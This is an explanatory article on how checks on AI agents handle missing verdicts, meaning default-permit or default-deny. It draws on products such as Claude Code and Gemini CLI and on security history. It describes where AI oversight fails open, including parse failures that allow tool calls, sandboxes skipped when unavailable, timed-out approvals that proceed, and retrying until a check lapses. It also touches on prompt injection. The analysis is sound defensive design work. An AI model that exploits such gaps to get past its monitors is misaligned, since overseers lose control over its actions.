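# Default-permit and default-deny in AI oversight

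## What do default-permit and default-deny mean?

Default-permit and default-deny are two rules for what happens when a check on an AI system produces no clear answer. Default-permit lets the action go ahead, and default-deny blocks it. Every check that can hold up an action follows one of these rules, even if its designer never considered the choice. For example, a program that waits forever for an answer in effect denies the action. The choice arises in filters that read a chatbot's replies, programs that approve a coding assistant's commands, and queues where people review an AI system's proposed actions. The choice is older than AI. It also arises in firewalls, file permissions and electric door locks, which are the source of most of the vocabulary.

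An overseer is whatever checks an AI system's input, output or action. It may be a classifier (a model that sorts text or actions into classes such as harmful and harmless), a set of rules in code, a person, or a sandbox (an enclosure, enforced by the operating system or network, that limits what a program can reach). The overseer's decision on one input, output or action is its verdict, which can be allow, block, or ask (pass the question to a human). Some designs use a different set of verdicts. For example, the guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of the ways agents fail, pass an action, block it, or send back corrective feedback such as the name of a missing parameter, after which the agent tries again.

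Many overseers now check agents. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as a program that calls one or more large language models while it runs and acts on their replies. One such action is a tool call, in which the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a shell command, and the program runs it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read, so that the model treats them as part of its task.

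An inline check must finish before the action takes effect. An asynchronous check runs alongside the action or after it, so it can raise an alarm but cannot prevent the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both through hooks, which are user-written checks that the program runs at fixed points, such as before each tool call. According to Anthropic, the setting that makes a failed hook block the action has no effect on hooks that run in the background. An asynchronous check therefore amounts to default-permit, because the action can go ahead whether the check passes, fails or never finishes.

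### Four situations without a clear verdict

A verdict can be missing for four reasons, and a designer can choose a different default for each.

When no rule mentions an action, the type of list determines the default. An allowlist permits only the actions it lists, while a denylist permits any action it doesn't list. Portland State University's course notes *Access Control and Authorization* point out that a denylist fails open when its author forgets an entry. Forgetting an entry in an allowlist blocks an action that somebody wanted.

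In the doubtful case, the overseer is working but unsure. With a classifier, this usually means a score close to the threshold between allow and block. A false positive is a harmless action that the overseer blocks, and a false negative is a harmful action that it allows. Default-deny in doubtful cases produces more false positives, while default-permit produces more false negatives. Which error is worse depends on the action. Neither is easy to count, because counting them requires examples with known right answers. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a description of a defence system for agents, notes that the share of requests a guardrail blocks is not an estimate of its false positives.

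Many false negatives occur when the overseer has no doubt. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tests a monitoring layer for robots that missed 38.7 percent of violations overall. No default would have caught those, because an overseer that detects no problem lets the action pass as usual.

A single classifier can block an action over one kind of uncertainty but not over another. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews proposed actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents this as a middle path between frequent requests for approval and no checks. According to Anthropic, if the agent wants to push code to a repository and the classifier cannot establish whether the repository is public, it does not block the push for that reason alone and judges the content by its other rules. But it does block the agent from force-deleting a directory whose name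 is stored in a variable if nothing it has received shows the variable's value, because it cannot tell what the command would delete.

A check fails when the overseer crashes, times out, can't be reached or returns something unreadable. Weng and colleagues found a clear example in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. A user can switch on a policy enforcer, which sends each proposed tool call to a model with the security rules and expects one of three replies: allow, deny, or ask the user. If the reply is empty or doesn't parse, or if the request fails, the code returns allow. Five of the function's six return paths allow the call, and only a readable reply can deny it.

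An unanswered request is a question to which a human has not replied. Even a careful reviewer may be away when it arrives. According to nocode.tech, in version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, the tool the agent uses to ask its user a question ("should I do A or B?") returned an instruction to proceed if the user did not answer within 60 seconds. Approval fatigue is a different problem, in which people who must approve many actions pay less attention and reply after hardly looking at the request.

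### Why "fails closed" says little by itself

Failing open means applying default-permit when a check fails, and failing closed means applying default-deny. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, if the oversight layer crashes, failing open lets the robot continue without monitoring, while failing closed halts all its actions. Weng and colleagues use "fail-open handling" more broadly, to include cases in which a program replaces an invalid reply with a default. In one of their examples, the default is to make no tool call. They found fail-open handling in this broader sense in 30 of the 40 agent systems they studied.

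A product can fail open in some places and closed in others, so a single label rarely fits the whole product. Claude Code, as of late 2026, is an example. In auto mode, Anthropic's server can review the agent's actions, and Claude Code denies an action if the review returns no verdict, for example because it timed out. Claude Code also reviews the finished report of a subagent, a second agent that the first has given part of the job. If the classifier is unavailable for that review, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. (The subagent's actions have already run by then, after their own checks, so withholding the report would not undo them.) If a hook crashes or times out before a tool call, the call usually proceeds to the ordinary permission checks, unless the user has set Claude Code to block on failure. If the sandbox cannot start because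 a component is missing, commands run without it unless someone has turned on a setting that is off by default.

By default, the program denies after the first of these four failed checks, permits with a warning after the second, and permits after the third and fourth. In unattended runs that start in the standard mode, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or hook has approved it.

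By contrast, the command-line program for Devin, Cognition's coding agent, will not start if the user or the user's company has requested the sandbox and it is unavailable. Cognition calls this fail-closed. The sandbox does not support Windows, so anyone who requests it there cannot use the agent.

One component's default can also override another's. In Gemini CLI, two guards that run after the policy enforcer would fail closed when a checker throws an error. Neither ever fires, because the enforcer has already turned every failure into an ordinary allow, so the system as a whole fails open.

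### The trouble with "fail-safe"

Engineers also use an older term, fail-safe, for both defaults. Door locks show how this came about. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin on the research buildings of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines a fail-safe lock as one that is unlocked when it has no power and a fail-secure lock as one that is locked. A door that unlocks in a power cut is safe for people inside who need to get out or be reached by rescuers, but unsafe for the goods inside. NIH wants fail-secure locks on doors to high-value or hazardous areas, including biocontainment laboratories, but those doors must also meet exit rules, so they usually stay locked to people outside and still open for people leaving.

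Computer security uses "fail-safe" in both senses. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out "fail-safe defaults" as the design principle that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. Slade (2006) records the opposite usage in *Dictionary of Information Security*, where a fail-safe system keeps granting access after its access controls break. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines the term both as a synonym for "fail-secure" and as a shutdown that prevents damage to data, property and life even if it compromises security. Shirey calls these "opposing design alternatives" and advises against using the term in internet documents without defining it.

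Fail open and fail closed are better terms because they describe what happens to the action without implying that the result is safe. For a robot, failing closed can be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for a gate between a language model and a robot's controls, rejects ordinary mission actions whenever the gate malfunctions but allows a small set of pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping or removing a dangerous force. Without that exception, a gate with a broken clock could keep the robot from stopping.

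### One upload, four overseers

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to investigate a fault. The agent writes a report containing extracts from the company's logs and proposes a command to upload the report to an external file-sharing website. The developer may want this because a contractor is waiting for the file. Or the agent may be following an instruction that an attacker planted in the logs.

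Four overseers could block the upload, and they work from different information. A content filter reads the text of the report but has no record of the contractor. A sandbox checks the destination but usually not the text. An automatic approver is a model that answers permission requests in place of the user. The one in Claude Code receives the developer's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but the requests Claude Code sends it leave out the results of those calls. It would therefore receive a command to upload a file to a site the developer may never have mentioned, but not the planted line. A human reviewer sees what the queue displays.

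The table gives the outcome for each overseer acting alone.

| Overseer | Situation | Under default-permit | Under default-deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Unlisted: the report matches no entry on the filter's list | The report goes out | The report stays, since only listed kinds of text may leave |
| Content filter | Doubtful: a column of numbers may be customer accounts | The report goes out | The report stays, even if the numbers are error codes |
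| Content filter | Failed check: the filter times out | The report goes out unread | The report stays, as does every other upload until the filter recovers |
| Sandbox | Unlisted: the website is on no list | The command connects | The sandbox refuses the connection |
| Sandbox | Failed check: the sandbox cannot start | The command runs with the user's full access | The command does not run, or the agent program does not start |
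| Automatic approver | Unlisted: its instructions do not cover file-sharing sites | The upload runs | The agent must find another way or stop |
| Automatic approver | Doubtful: the developer said "share it" but not with whom | The upload runs | The approver blocks until the developer names the site |
| Automatic approver | Failed check: its reply does not parse | The upload runs without review | The approver's silence counts as a refusal |
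| Human queue | Unlisted: the reviewers' guidelines do not mention uploads | The reviewer lets it pass | The reviewer refuses it |
| Human queue | Doubtful: the reviewer cannot tell whether the extracts are confidential | The reviewer lets it pass | The reviewer refuses it |
| Human queue | Failed check: the request never reaches a screen | The upload runs and nobody knows of it | The agent waits, or gives up |
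| Human queue | Unanswered: the reviewer is asleep | The upload runs when the time limit expires | The upload does not run until somebody answers |

The sandbox has no row for doubtful cases because a website is either on its list or not. The nearest equivalent is text that it cannot interpret. Cognition lets administrators exempt certain commands from Devin's sandbox, but a command that the program cannot parse gets no exemption. Anthropic's Claude Code is similarly cautious with network addresses that can be read in more than one way. It blocks every reading of an address on a denylist, and it never allows more than the user wrote on an allowlist. But a denylist entry with no possible reading blocks nothing, so a bad enough typo results in default-permit.

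Real products also combine rows. In Claude Code's sandbox, the list of permitted websites starts empty, so the file-sharing site is an unlisted case. The next step depends on the settings. Normally, the command waits while Claude Code asks the user. In auto mode, the agent has to name the site alongside the command, and the classifier reviews the two together. A strict allowlist refuses the connection, but without one, the mode that bypasses permission checks allows it. If the classifier recognises the log extracts as sensitive, no default applies, because its rules already block sending sensitive data to outside addresses.

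Only the human queue has a row for the unanswered request, but a request can also go unanswered under any other overseer that can return the verdict "ask". Even a sandbox that looks strict because it asks about every unlisted website will let the report out if its question goes to a reviewer who is asleep and the queue runs under default-permit.

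## What has security engineering learned about the two defaults?

Security engineers have mostly argued for default-deny, and one of their main reasons is that people notice its mistakes sooner. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) gave an early version of this argument. Multics, an operating system that let many people share one computer, kept a list of who could open each file and refused access to any user who matched no entry.

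Saltzer had two reasons for this rule. In a large system, somebody will forget to think about some of the files, and it is safer if the forgotten ones are closed. Mistakes are also easier to notice in a list of permissions than in a list of exclusions. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person complains, so the administrator corrects the list. A mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let in someone who should not have access, and in normal use nobody may notice. Saltzer and Schroeder repeated the argument in 1975 for their principle of "fail-safe defaults" and credited E. Glaser with suggesting the idea in 1965.

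*Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides on the 1975 paper, adds that intruders tend not to report the gaps they find. The slides also give examples of how such gaps survive testing. The mail program sendmail had a password-protected "wizard mode" for remote debugging. In production, sendmail loaded a saved copy of its settings that kept wizard mode switched on but lost the password, and the code required no password when none was set. The password had worked when developers tested it without the saved copy. If the code had refused access when the password was missing, the first engineer to try wizard mode in production would have discovered the fault.

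Java had a similar weakness. In version 1.1 of its development kit, the library function for creating a directory called a security check before creating it. If a programmer forgot to include the check, the function would still work, but hostile code could use it too. According to the slides, there were 70 such checks, and programmers had to remember to include each one.

Denylists can also fail when the same resource has more than one name. An administrator may forbid access to a directory called "private", but the web server may also accept a path to it that has a doubled slash, or one that goes through another user's directory and back. A denylist has to include every version or convert them all to a standard form. An allowlist rejects the unusual spellings automatically, and legitimate users seldom need them.

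### When nobody complains

The argument from complaints covers only one of the two mistakes that a list of permissions can contain. An administrator can leave out an entry or add one too many, and nobody complains about having too much access. Complaints can even lead administrators to grant too much. When an employee asks for help opening a file, the administrator could grant access to that file alone, but granting access to the whole folder takes no more effort and prevents the next complaint. After enough complaints, the system still denies by default, but its list permits far more than anyone needs.

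Broad permissions also make exclusions necessary. In Multics, the owner of a file could give everyone on a project access and then add an entry that shut out one member, Smith. In a footnote, Saltzer admitted that this broke the principle, but the alternative was to list every other member by name. If the owner misspelled Smith's name, Smith would keep access through the project's entry, and probably nobody would notice. Multics had once checked whether the names in new entries belonged to real users, which could have caught the error. Its developers dropped the check because the error messages let anyone find out who had an account.

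People who are refused access may also bypass the control instead of complaining. Saltzer warned that users start to bypass a single administrator who has to make too many of the decisions, so Multics let users control access to their own files. The lecture slides give the example of employees who think the firewall is too strict and connect a modem to their office machine to dial in from home. The administrator then receives fewer complaints, although the network has become less secure.

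Even a useful complaint comes only when somebody needs the missing permission. The slides suggest granting a program no permissions and seeing where errors occur to find out what it needs, but they caution that testing every feature this way is hard. A missing permission for an emergency procedure might therefore go unnoticed until the emergency.

Another difficulty is that a refused program reports the refusal only if someone has written code to do so. A coding agent whose command is blocked may try a different one, and its user may never learn of the block. The detectability argument applies to agents only if somebody records the refusals and reads them.

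### Ranum's case against default-permit

Marcus Ranum, who wrote a firewall product in 1994, puts "Default Permit" first in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) and "Enumerating Badness", the practice of listing everything harmful, second. Early network managers blocked a few risky services at the firewall and let everything else through. Whenever someone found a weakness in a service that wasn't blocked, the managers had to react before an attacker used it.

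Ranum applied the same reasoning to programs. He had about 30 legitimate applications installed on his computer, while a typical antivirus product listed more than 75,000 viruses, with hundreds of new threats appearing every month. He argued that it would be easier to list the 30 applications and block every other program.

Ranum's two figures differ in scope, because the 30 programs were on one machine and the 75,000 viruses came from the whole world. Kurt Wismer, a commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog, objected to a similar comparison, saying that data from companies that sell allowlists show far more new legitimate program files than new malicious ones. Ranum's figures are still right for the owner of a single machine, who needs to list only what that machine runs but could receive any of the viruses, though not for a company that keeps a single list for all its customers. By the same reasoning,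 an allowlist is much more practical for an agent that runs the same few build commands every day than for a chatbot that must answer anything.

Ranum also described applying the idea to a banking website. The client wanted to divert known attacks, but Ranum persuaded them to list every correctly formed web address on the site and divert all other requests to a locked-down server. He reports that the site held up well. This is only one site, with nothing to compare it to, and it is a favourable case because a bank knows all of its own addresses.

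His log analyser is perhaps a better model for oversight. The first version searched a firewall's logs for known signs of trouble. The second discarded the entries he knew were uninteresting and showed the administrator the rest, and it found faults he would never have thought to look for. It sent unlisted entries to a person, much as the verdict "ask" does, but without holding up traffic.

In *Markus Ranum an Idealist to a Fault*, a reply written soon after the essay, Daniel Miessler agreed that listing what is good is a great idea in principle, but he raised a practical objection. Administrators look after systems that other people wrote, he argued, and many barely have the power to get patches installed, let alone redesign security. Ranum had anticipated a version of this objection from executives who said their networks were too complicated to list, and had answered that a chief technology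 officer ought to know what the technology is doing. That is a fair answer to an executive, but it does not help an administrator who lacks the power to change the systems.

Schneier's reply, *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* (2011), recommends an allowlist where few people may enter, such as an office, and a denylist where nearly everyone may, such as a casino. Border control uses both lists and has officers inspect the people on neither, which requires a lot of staff. General-purpose computers had traditionally used denylists for programs because people's needs varied too much for an allowlist, but a computer in a hotel lobby could allow only a short list of programs.

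Even a short list can be hard to enforce. Mike Toecker, a commenter from the electric power industry, wrote that the industry's control systems run only a small set of programs, so it was very interested in allowlists. But the programs were old, called other small programs and loaded components as they ran, which made the lists difficult to apply. Schneier raised a different concern, that whoever keeps the list gains power over the user. He thought Apple controlled which programs could run on the iPhone mainly for economic reasons, although it marketed this control partly as security.

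### Browsers and the unanswered check

Saltzer and Ranum were mostly concerned with unlisted cases and mistakes in the rules. For many years, web browsers had to handle failed checks.

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends it a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. If someone steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, so the browser needs a way to check for revocation. It can download the authority's full list of revoked certificates, but APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that this was too slow for most browsers, so the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let them look up one certificate at a time. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the authority's server, which returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". If no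 reply comes, the browser can accept the certificate anyway, which engineers call soft-fail (failing open), or reject it, which they call hard-fail (failing closed).

Adam Langley, who worked on security for Google's Chrome browser, tested how browsers handled failed revocation checks by routing their traffic through a program that returned an error to every check. He reported the results in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. Internet Explorer 8 loaded the page with no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 removed a mark that it gave to certificates with stricter identity checks, a change Langley himself missed at first. Chrome 12 showed a warning, but it used the same one for a lesser fault, and Langley suspected that many people would ignore it. The failed checks were as hard to notice as the gaps in Saltzer's exclusion lists.

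Browser makers chose soft-fail partly because OCSP servers were sometimes unreachable for harmless reasons, as Langley wrote in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Hotel Wi-Fi networks, for example, often blocked the server that could confirm the login page's certificate, so guests could not have logged in under hard-fail. An outage at one certificate authority would also have disabled every site that used its certificates, which would have made the authorities' servers a tempting target for attackers.

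Not everyone accepted that hard-fail was impractical. *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* reports that GRC's staff had used Firefox's optional hard-fail setting since it first appeared without any problems. But slides from Insufficient Coffee (2022) report that 10 percent of Firefox's revocation checks timed out. If that figure is typical, hard-fail for everyone would have caused a great many connections to be refused.

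Langley argued that soft-fail did not help in the situation it was meant for. To misuse a stolen certificate, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi access point. An attacker who can do that can usually block the revocation check too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft-fail to a seat belt that works 99 percent of the time but snaps in a crash.

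The criticism is weaker when the attacker controls traffic near the website and cannot block the user's revocation check. In 2011, Langley thought the check would work in that case, but by 2014 he had found two ways around it. The attacker could attach an old reply from before the revocation, because replies stayed valid for days, or use control of the site to obtain new certificates from other authorities faster than the real owner could have them revoked.

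He did identify one good use for soft-fail, which is checking the signature on a program or document that may have come by email. To defeat the check, the sender of a malicious program would have to gain control of the recipient's network, which is much harder than sending an email. A check that fails open can therefore be worth having if the attacker cannot easily make it fail. Attackers can easily cause some network monitors to fail by flooding them with traffic until they stop inspecting it.

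### What replaced the live check

Chrome stopped making most of these live checks in 2012. Google instead began sending each copy of Chrome a list of important revocations, called a CRLSet, through the browser's update system. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to keep blocking them from the revocation until the attack. With a live check, a few seconds of interference at the right moment were enough.

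A CRLSet leaves out most revocations. Langley had hoped that authorities would separate urgent revocations from administrative ones, such as those for certificates that a site had merely replaced, but they mostly did not. The full lists looked too large to send to everyone. In *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), he reported finding 4.2 million revocations in a quick search, enough to fill 39 megabytes, and guessed that the total could reach 300 megabytes within five years. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (2025) cites Cloudflare's estimate that the extra revocations after Heartbleed, a 2014 software flaw that exposed many sites' keys, added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bandwidth bill.

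Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, in *CRLite*, found a way to compress the whole set. They start with a Bloom filter, a compact summary of a list that never misses an item on the list but sometimes wrongly matches an item that is not on it. Public logs and internet scans provide a nearly complete collection of certificates, so a server can test them all against the filter and find the wrong matches in advance. It puts those into a second filter, puts the second filter's errors into a third, and continues until no errors remain. With data from January 2017, the filters represented about 30 million certificates in 10 megabytes, and daily updates averaged 580 kilobytes. They argued that the browser can fail closed because it has the status of every known certificate on the user's machine.

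This took years to reach ordinary users. Mozilla found that the early design used too much bandwidth and developed a more compact one. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that the new version has been on for all desktop users since Firefox 137. It downloads about 300 kilobytes a day and covers all revocations in the public certificate logs, while Chrome's list covers roughly 1 percent (about 35,000 of four million). As the share of checks using CRLite rose from zero to 80 percent, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that CRLite came to Android phones with Firefox 145.

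Making the check local does not by itself resolve the dilemma between security and availability. Chrome's check is local and almost always produces an answer, but it accepts most revoked certificates, so Larisch and colleagues classify it as fail-open. Moving the check to the user's machine reduced the number of failed checks, but preventing the false negatives took nearly complete data.

Some gaps remain even with good data. Firefox updates its data every 12 hours, so it can accept a certificate that an authority revoked an hour ago. When Mozilla was testing the system, Insufficient Coffee (2020) listed other possible results, including a certificate too new for the filter and an unavailable filter. In 2022, Firefox still fell back to OCSP in such cases, which failed open. With Firefox 142, Mozilla turned OCSP off for certificates whose authority had verified only control of the domain name.

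Certificates are also an unusually easy case, because someone can work out the answers in advance. But an overseer reviewing an AI agent's commands will often see ones that nobody has written before. The overseer's developer can run the reviewing model on the user's machine, which removes network failures, but the model can still crash or return an unreadable reply.

OCSP is now disappearing, though mainly for a different reason. Let's Encrypt, one of the largest certificate authorities, turned off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. At its peak earlier that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) gives privacy as the primary reason, since each request revealed to the authority which site a person at a particular internet address was visiting, and the effort of running the service as the second. Google's certificate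 authority planned to follow but postponed the change to May 1, 2026, because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

Let's Encrypt also ended an option that let site owners choose to fail closed. A website can fetch the signed OCSP reply itself and attach it to its certificate, so the browser doesn't have to look it up. The "Must Staple" option added a marker to the certificate that required the site to attach a reply, so an attacker could not avoid the check by leaving the reply out. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP* states that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested this option.

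Langley preferred to issue certificates that last only a few days. To revoke one, the authority stops renewing it. If the authority's servers are down for six hours, sites are unaffected because they still have valid certificates. If the servers are down for days, the certificates expire and browsers reject them. This is default-deny with a delay, which gives the authority time to repair an ordinary fault before anyone is refused. But a thief can use a stolen key until the current certificate expires.

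### Kubernetes changes its default

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across a group of machines called a cluster, makes the choice between the two defaults an explicit setting. Every change to a cluster goes through a central program, the API server. An administrator can have the API server call another program, an admission webhook, before accepting a change. A company might use a webhook to reject software that requests full control of a machine.

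The failurePolicy setting determines what happens if a call to the webhook times out or returns an error. "Ignore" lets the change through, and "Fail" rejects it. Ignore was the default in the v1beta1 configuration format. In v1, the developers made Fail the default and shortened the default time limit from 30 seconds to 10, so an unresponsive webhook now blocks changes by default but delays each one for less time.

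Browser makers kept soft-fail, while Kubernetes changed its webhook default to hard-fail. One difference is that someone browsing the web can do nothing about a certificate authority's broken server, whereas a cluster's administrator usually controls the webhook and can fix it or switch it off.

Failing closed can still prevent a cluster from recovering without an administrator. A webhook often runs inside the cluster it protects. Suppose it reviews every new pod, the unit in which Kubernetes starts software, and all of its own pods stop. Kubernetes tries to create replacements, and the API server calls the webhook for approval, but the webhook is down and can't reply. Under Fail, the API server rejects the replacements and all other new pods until an administrator changes or removes the webhook's configuration. Administrators can prevent this by exempting the part of the cluster where the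 webhook runs, but then anyone who can start software there can avoid the review.

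## When does each default cost less?

When a check fails, the cheaper default depends on how many of the unchecked actions are harmful, how much damage a harmful one does, and how much it costs to block a harmless one. Let q be the share of harmful actions among those left unchecked, H the harm from one of them, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Under default-permit, the expected cost per action is qH. Under default-deny, it is (1 − q)B. Denying is therefore cheaper when

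qH > (1 − q)B, or equivalently q > B / (B + H).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for blocking an action is a 1 in 2 chance that it is harmful. If allowing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1 in 100. This is a simple case of a rule that Elkan (2001) derives in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for classifiers whose two kinds of error are not equally bad. Under this rule, it can be right to block an action that is probably harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

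In that example, the bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2 percent if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 23 percent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 percent. A single default for actions of every size will therefore be wrong for some of them.

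B already includes the value of the work that did not get done, so also counting that value as a gain for default-permit would count it twice. Elkan found a similar mistake in a published German loan dataset, whose cost table mixed two baselines.

### An invented example

Suppose an overseer fails while a company's agents are proposing actions. In this invented example, a harmful action costs $50,000, and blocking a harmless one costs $2, mostly in delay. Default-deny costs less if the share of proposed actions that are harmful is above 2/50,002, or about 1 in 25,000.

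| What happens during the failure | Cost of permitting | Cost of denying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful | $5,000 | About $2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 actions is harmful | $500 | About $2,000 |
| An attacker adds ten harmful actions | About $500,000 | About $2,000 |
| An attacker only prolongs the failure, until the agents have proposed 10,000 harmless actions | Nothing | $20,000 |

The first two rows are averages. At 1 in 10,000, about nine failures in ten will include no harmful action, so permitting will cost nothing in those cases. A company that judges default-permit by its last few outages will therefore probably underestimate its cost. A company that could not survive a $50,000 loss should deny at a lower q than the formula gives, because the formula treats one large loss as equal to many small ones with the same total.

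The third row shows why nobody should estimate q during a failure from normal traffic. The attacker's ten actions raise q to about 1 in 100, even if q was 1 in 100,000 in the previous year's logs. *Reliability, Security, and AI Risk*, a set of notes on a security textbook, explains that an engineer planning for reliability assumes that something will go wrong at some point, while one planning for security assumes that an adversary may be trying to make it go wrong at any point. Normal traffic is a reasonable guide to q during a disk fault that no outsider knows about, but not during a failure that an attacker can cause or detect.

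The chance of an attack during the failure may be easier to estimate than q. In the example, denying costs about $2,000 and a single harmful action costs $50,000, so denying is cheaper if the chance of one such action is above 4 percent.

Under default-deny, someone who wants to disrupt the company can do so by keeping the overseer down, without getting a harmful action past it, as the fourth row shows. But this attacker would have to block 250,000 harmless actions to do as much damage as ten harmful actions would. In a chapter on resilience, Google recommends that servers detect their own failures, because an attacker might fake an external signal and force a whole fleet into an outage. It also suggests giving security traffic priority on the network, so that congestion is less likely to cut off the checks.

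### The same rule for doubtful cases

In doubtful cases, the same inequality applies, but with q replaced by the estimated probability that the particular action is harmful. That estimate also depends on the share of harmful actions in the traffic, and Elkan proved how a classifier's probabilities should change when that share changes. Suppose a classifier correctly gives an action a 1 percent chance of being harmful when 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful. If an attack raises that share to 1 in 100, the same action has about a 50 percent chance of being harmful. The correction assumes that harmful actions still look the same, so it does not cover an attacker with a new method.

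A product's thresholds imply a view about which errors are worse, and its different defaults can imply different views. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls inside an operating system's kernel. In one step, a model rates each call, and the system denies the call only if the model labels it dangerous with a confidence above 0.90. If the confidence is between 0.70 and 0.90, the system allows the call and logs a warning. If these confidences are accurate probabilities, the 0.90 cutoff minimizes expected loss only when blocking a harmless call is nine times as bad as allowing a harmful one.

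But while the model is unavailable, the system denies every tool call. With the same costs, that would have the lowest cost only if more than 90 percent of the unchecked calls were harmful. The difference may be justified, because other layers also check the doubtful calls and an attacker might cause the model to fail. Still, a designer who writes down B and H will notice such differences and have to explain them.

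### What changes the two costs

Retries can reduce the harm from blocking. If an agent can repeat a blocked request a minute later, B is the harm from a minute's delay, not from losing the work. But Google warns that failed requests use up computing resources, and that aggressive retries can turn one failure into a series of them. Thousands of agents retrying at once might keep a recovering overseer down. Retries also help attackers. If an overseer fails open on 0.1 percent of requests at random, an attacker who keeps sending the same harmful action will need about 1,000 attempts on average to get it through. Limiting the number of attempts after a refusal makes this much harder.

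A ten-second outage may do no harm, but one that lasts a day can lose a company a contract. Google measures recovery time until the last affected copy of a component works again, so it advises against putting critical points of failure in programs on users' devices, where updates are slow. An overseer that runs on a company's own servers may be down for minutes, but a faulty one shipped to customers can keep blocking until each of them installs the repair.

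When many customers share a check, the total harm from blocking is high. According to sysdesign-wiki, an error in a module at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, caused an outage of about 25 minutes on December 5, 2025. Cloudflare then planned to make such errors fail open. If a configuration file was corrupt, the system would return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Returning to a known good state is better when possible, because the check keeps working and neither default applies.

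H is lower if someone can undo the action. Suppose backups let the company in the invented example reverse 99 of every 100 harmful actions for $100 each. The average harm falls from $50,000 to about $600, and the threshold rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 300. Default-permit would then be cheaper in both rows without an attacker. Backups help only if somebody notices the damage while the backup still exists, and they can't recall a customer list that an agent has sent to a stranger.

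Blocking can also lead users to switch the check off, which leaves them exposed long after the failure is over. Suppose q is 1 in 10,000, and a user responds to the blocking by switching off an overseer that would have caught every harmful action. If it stays off for the next 10,000 actions, the expected harm is $50,000. Denying saves $3,000 during the failure, so it is no longer worthwhile if the chance of this response is above 6 percent. That chance depends on how often the overseer fails and how easily a user can turn it off.

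In physical systems, blocking an action can be as harmful as permitting one. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes a robot system that fails closed by default, but acknowledges that this may itself cause failures in time-critical operations. If wrongly blocking an action also costs $50,000, the threshold in the example is one half, so default-permit costs less unless most of the unchecked actions are harmful. *AuthGuard-R* has a separate rule for emergency actions, which are the most harmful to block. They include returning to a marked safe position and requesting human help, and each is allowed only in narrow conditions.

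The person who chooses the default may not suffer both the delays and the harm it can cause. A developer loses time waiting for an agent to finish, but a leak may mostly harm the developer's customers. A developer who considers only their own losses will therefore choose default-permit too often.

### When every check can stop the action

Many systems run several overseers in sequence, and each can block an action. If five overseers fail closed and each is down 0.1 percent of the time, their outages block about 0.5 percent of actions (1 − 0.999⁵), assuming they fail independently. If all five run on the same server and fail only when it does, their outages block 0.1 percent.

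For checks that fail open, sharing a server has the opposite effect. An action passes without any check only if all five are down at once. This would almost never happen with independent failures, but with a shared server it happens 0.1 percent of the time. A designer who adds checks so that some still work when others fail should therefore keep them on separate servers.

### Voting among overseers

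Overseers can also vote. Engineers have studied voting in safety instrumented systems, which shut down an industrial process when sensors detect danger. Such a system can fail to shut the plant down when it should (a missed trip) or shut it down for no reason (a spurious trip). These errors correspond to an overseer's false negatives and false positives.

Voting rules are usually written "M out of N", meaning that the plant shuts down if at least M of its N devices vote for it. Under a one-out-of-two rule, either device can shut the plant down, so the system misses a real danger only if both devices do. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, explain that an M-out-of-N system can tolerate N − M devices that fail to respond and M − 1 that respond when there is no danger. These two numbers add up to N − 1, so with a fixed number of devices, more tolerance for one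 kind of error means less for the other.

In AI oversight, suppose each overseer misses 10 percent of harmful actions and blocks 1 percent of harmless ones, independently of the others. The last two columns give the cost per 1,000 actions, excluding the cost of running the overseers, with the same invented H and B as before.

| Rule | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Cost if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | Cost if 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
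|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 10% | 1% | $520 | $70 |
| Any of two blocks | 1% | 2% | $90 | $45 |
| Both of two must block | 19% | 0.01% | $950 | $95 |
| Two of three must block | 2.8% | 0.03% | $141 | $15 |

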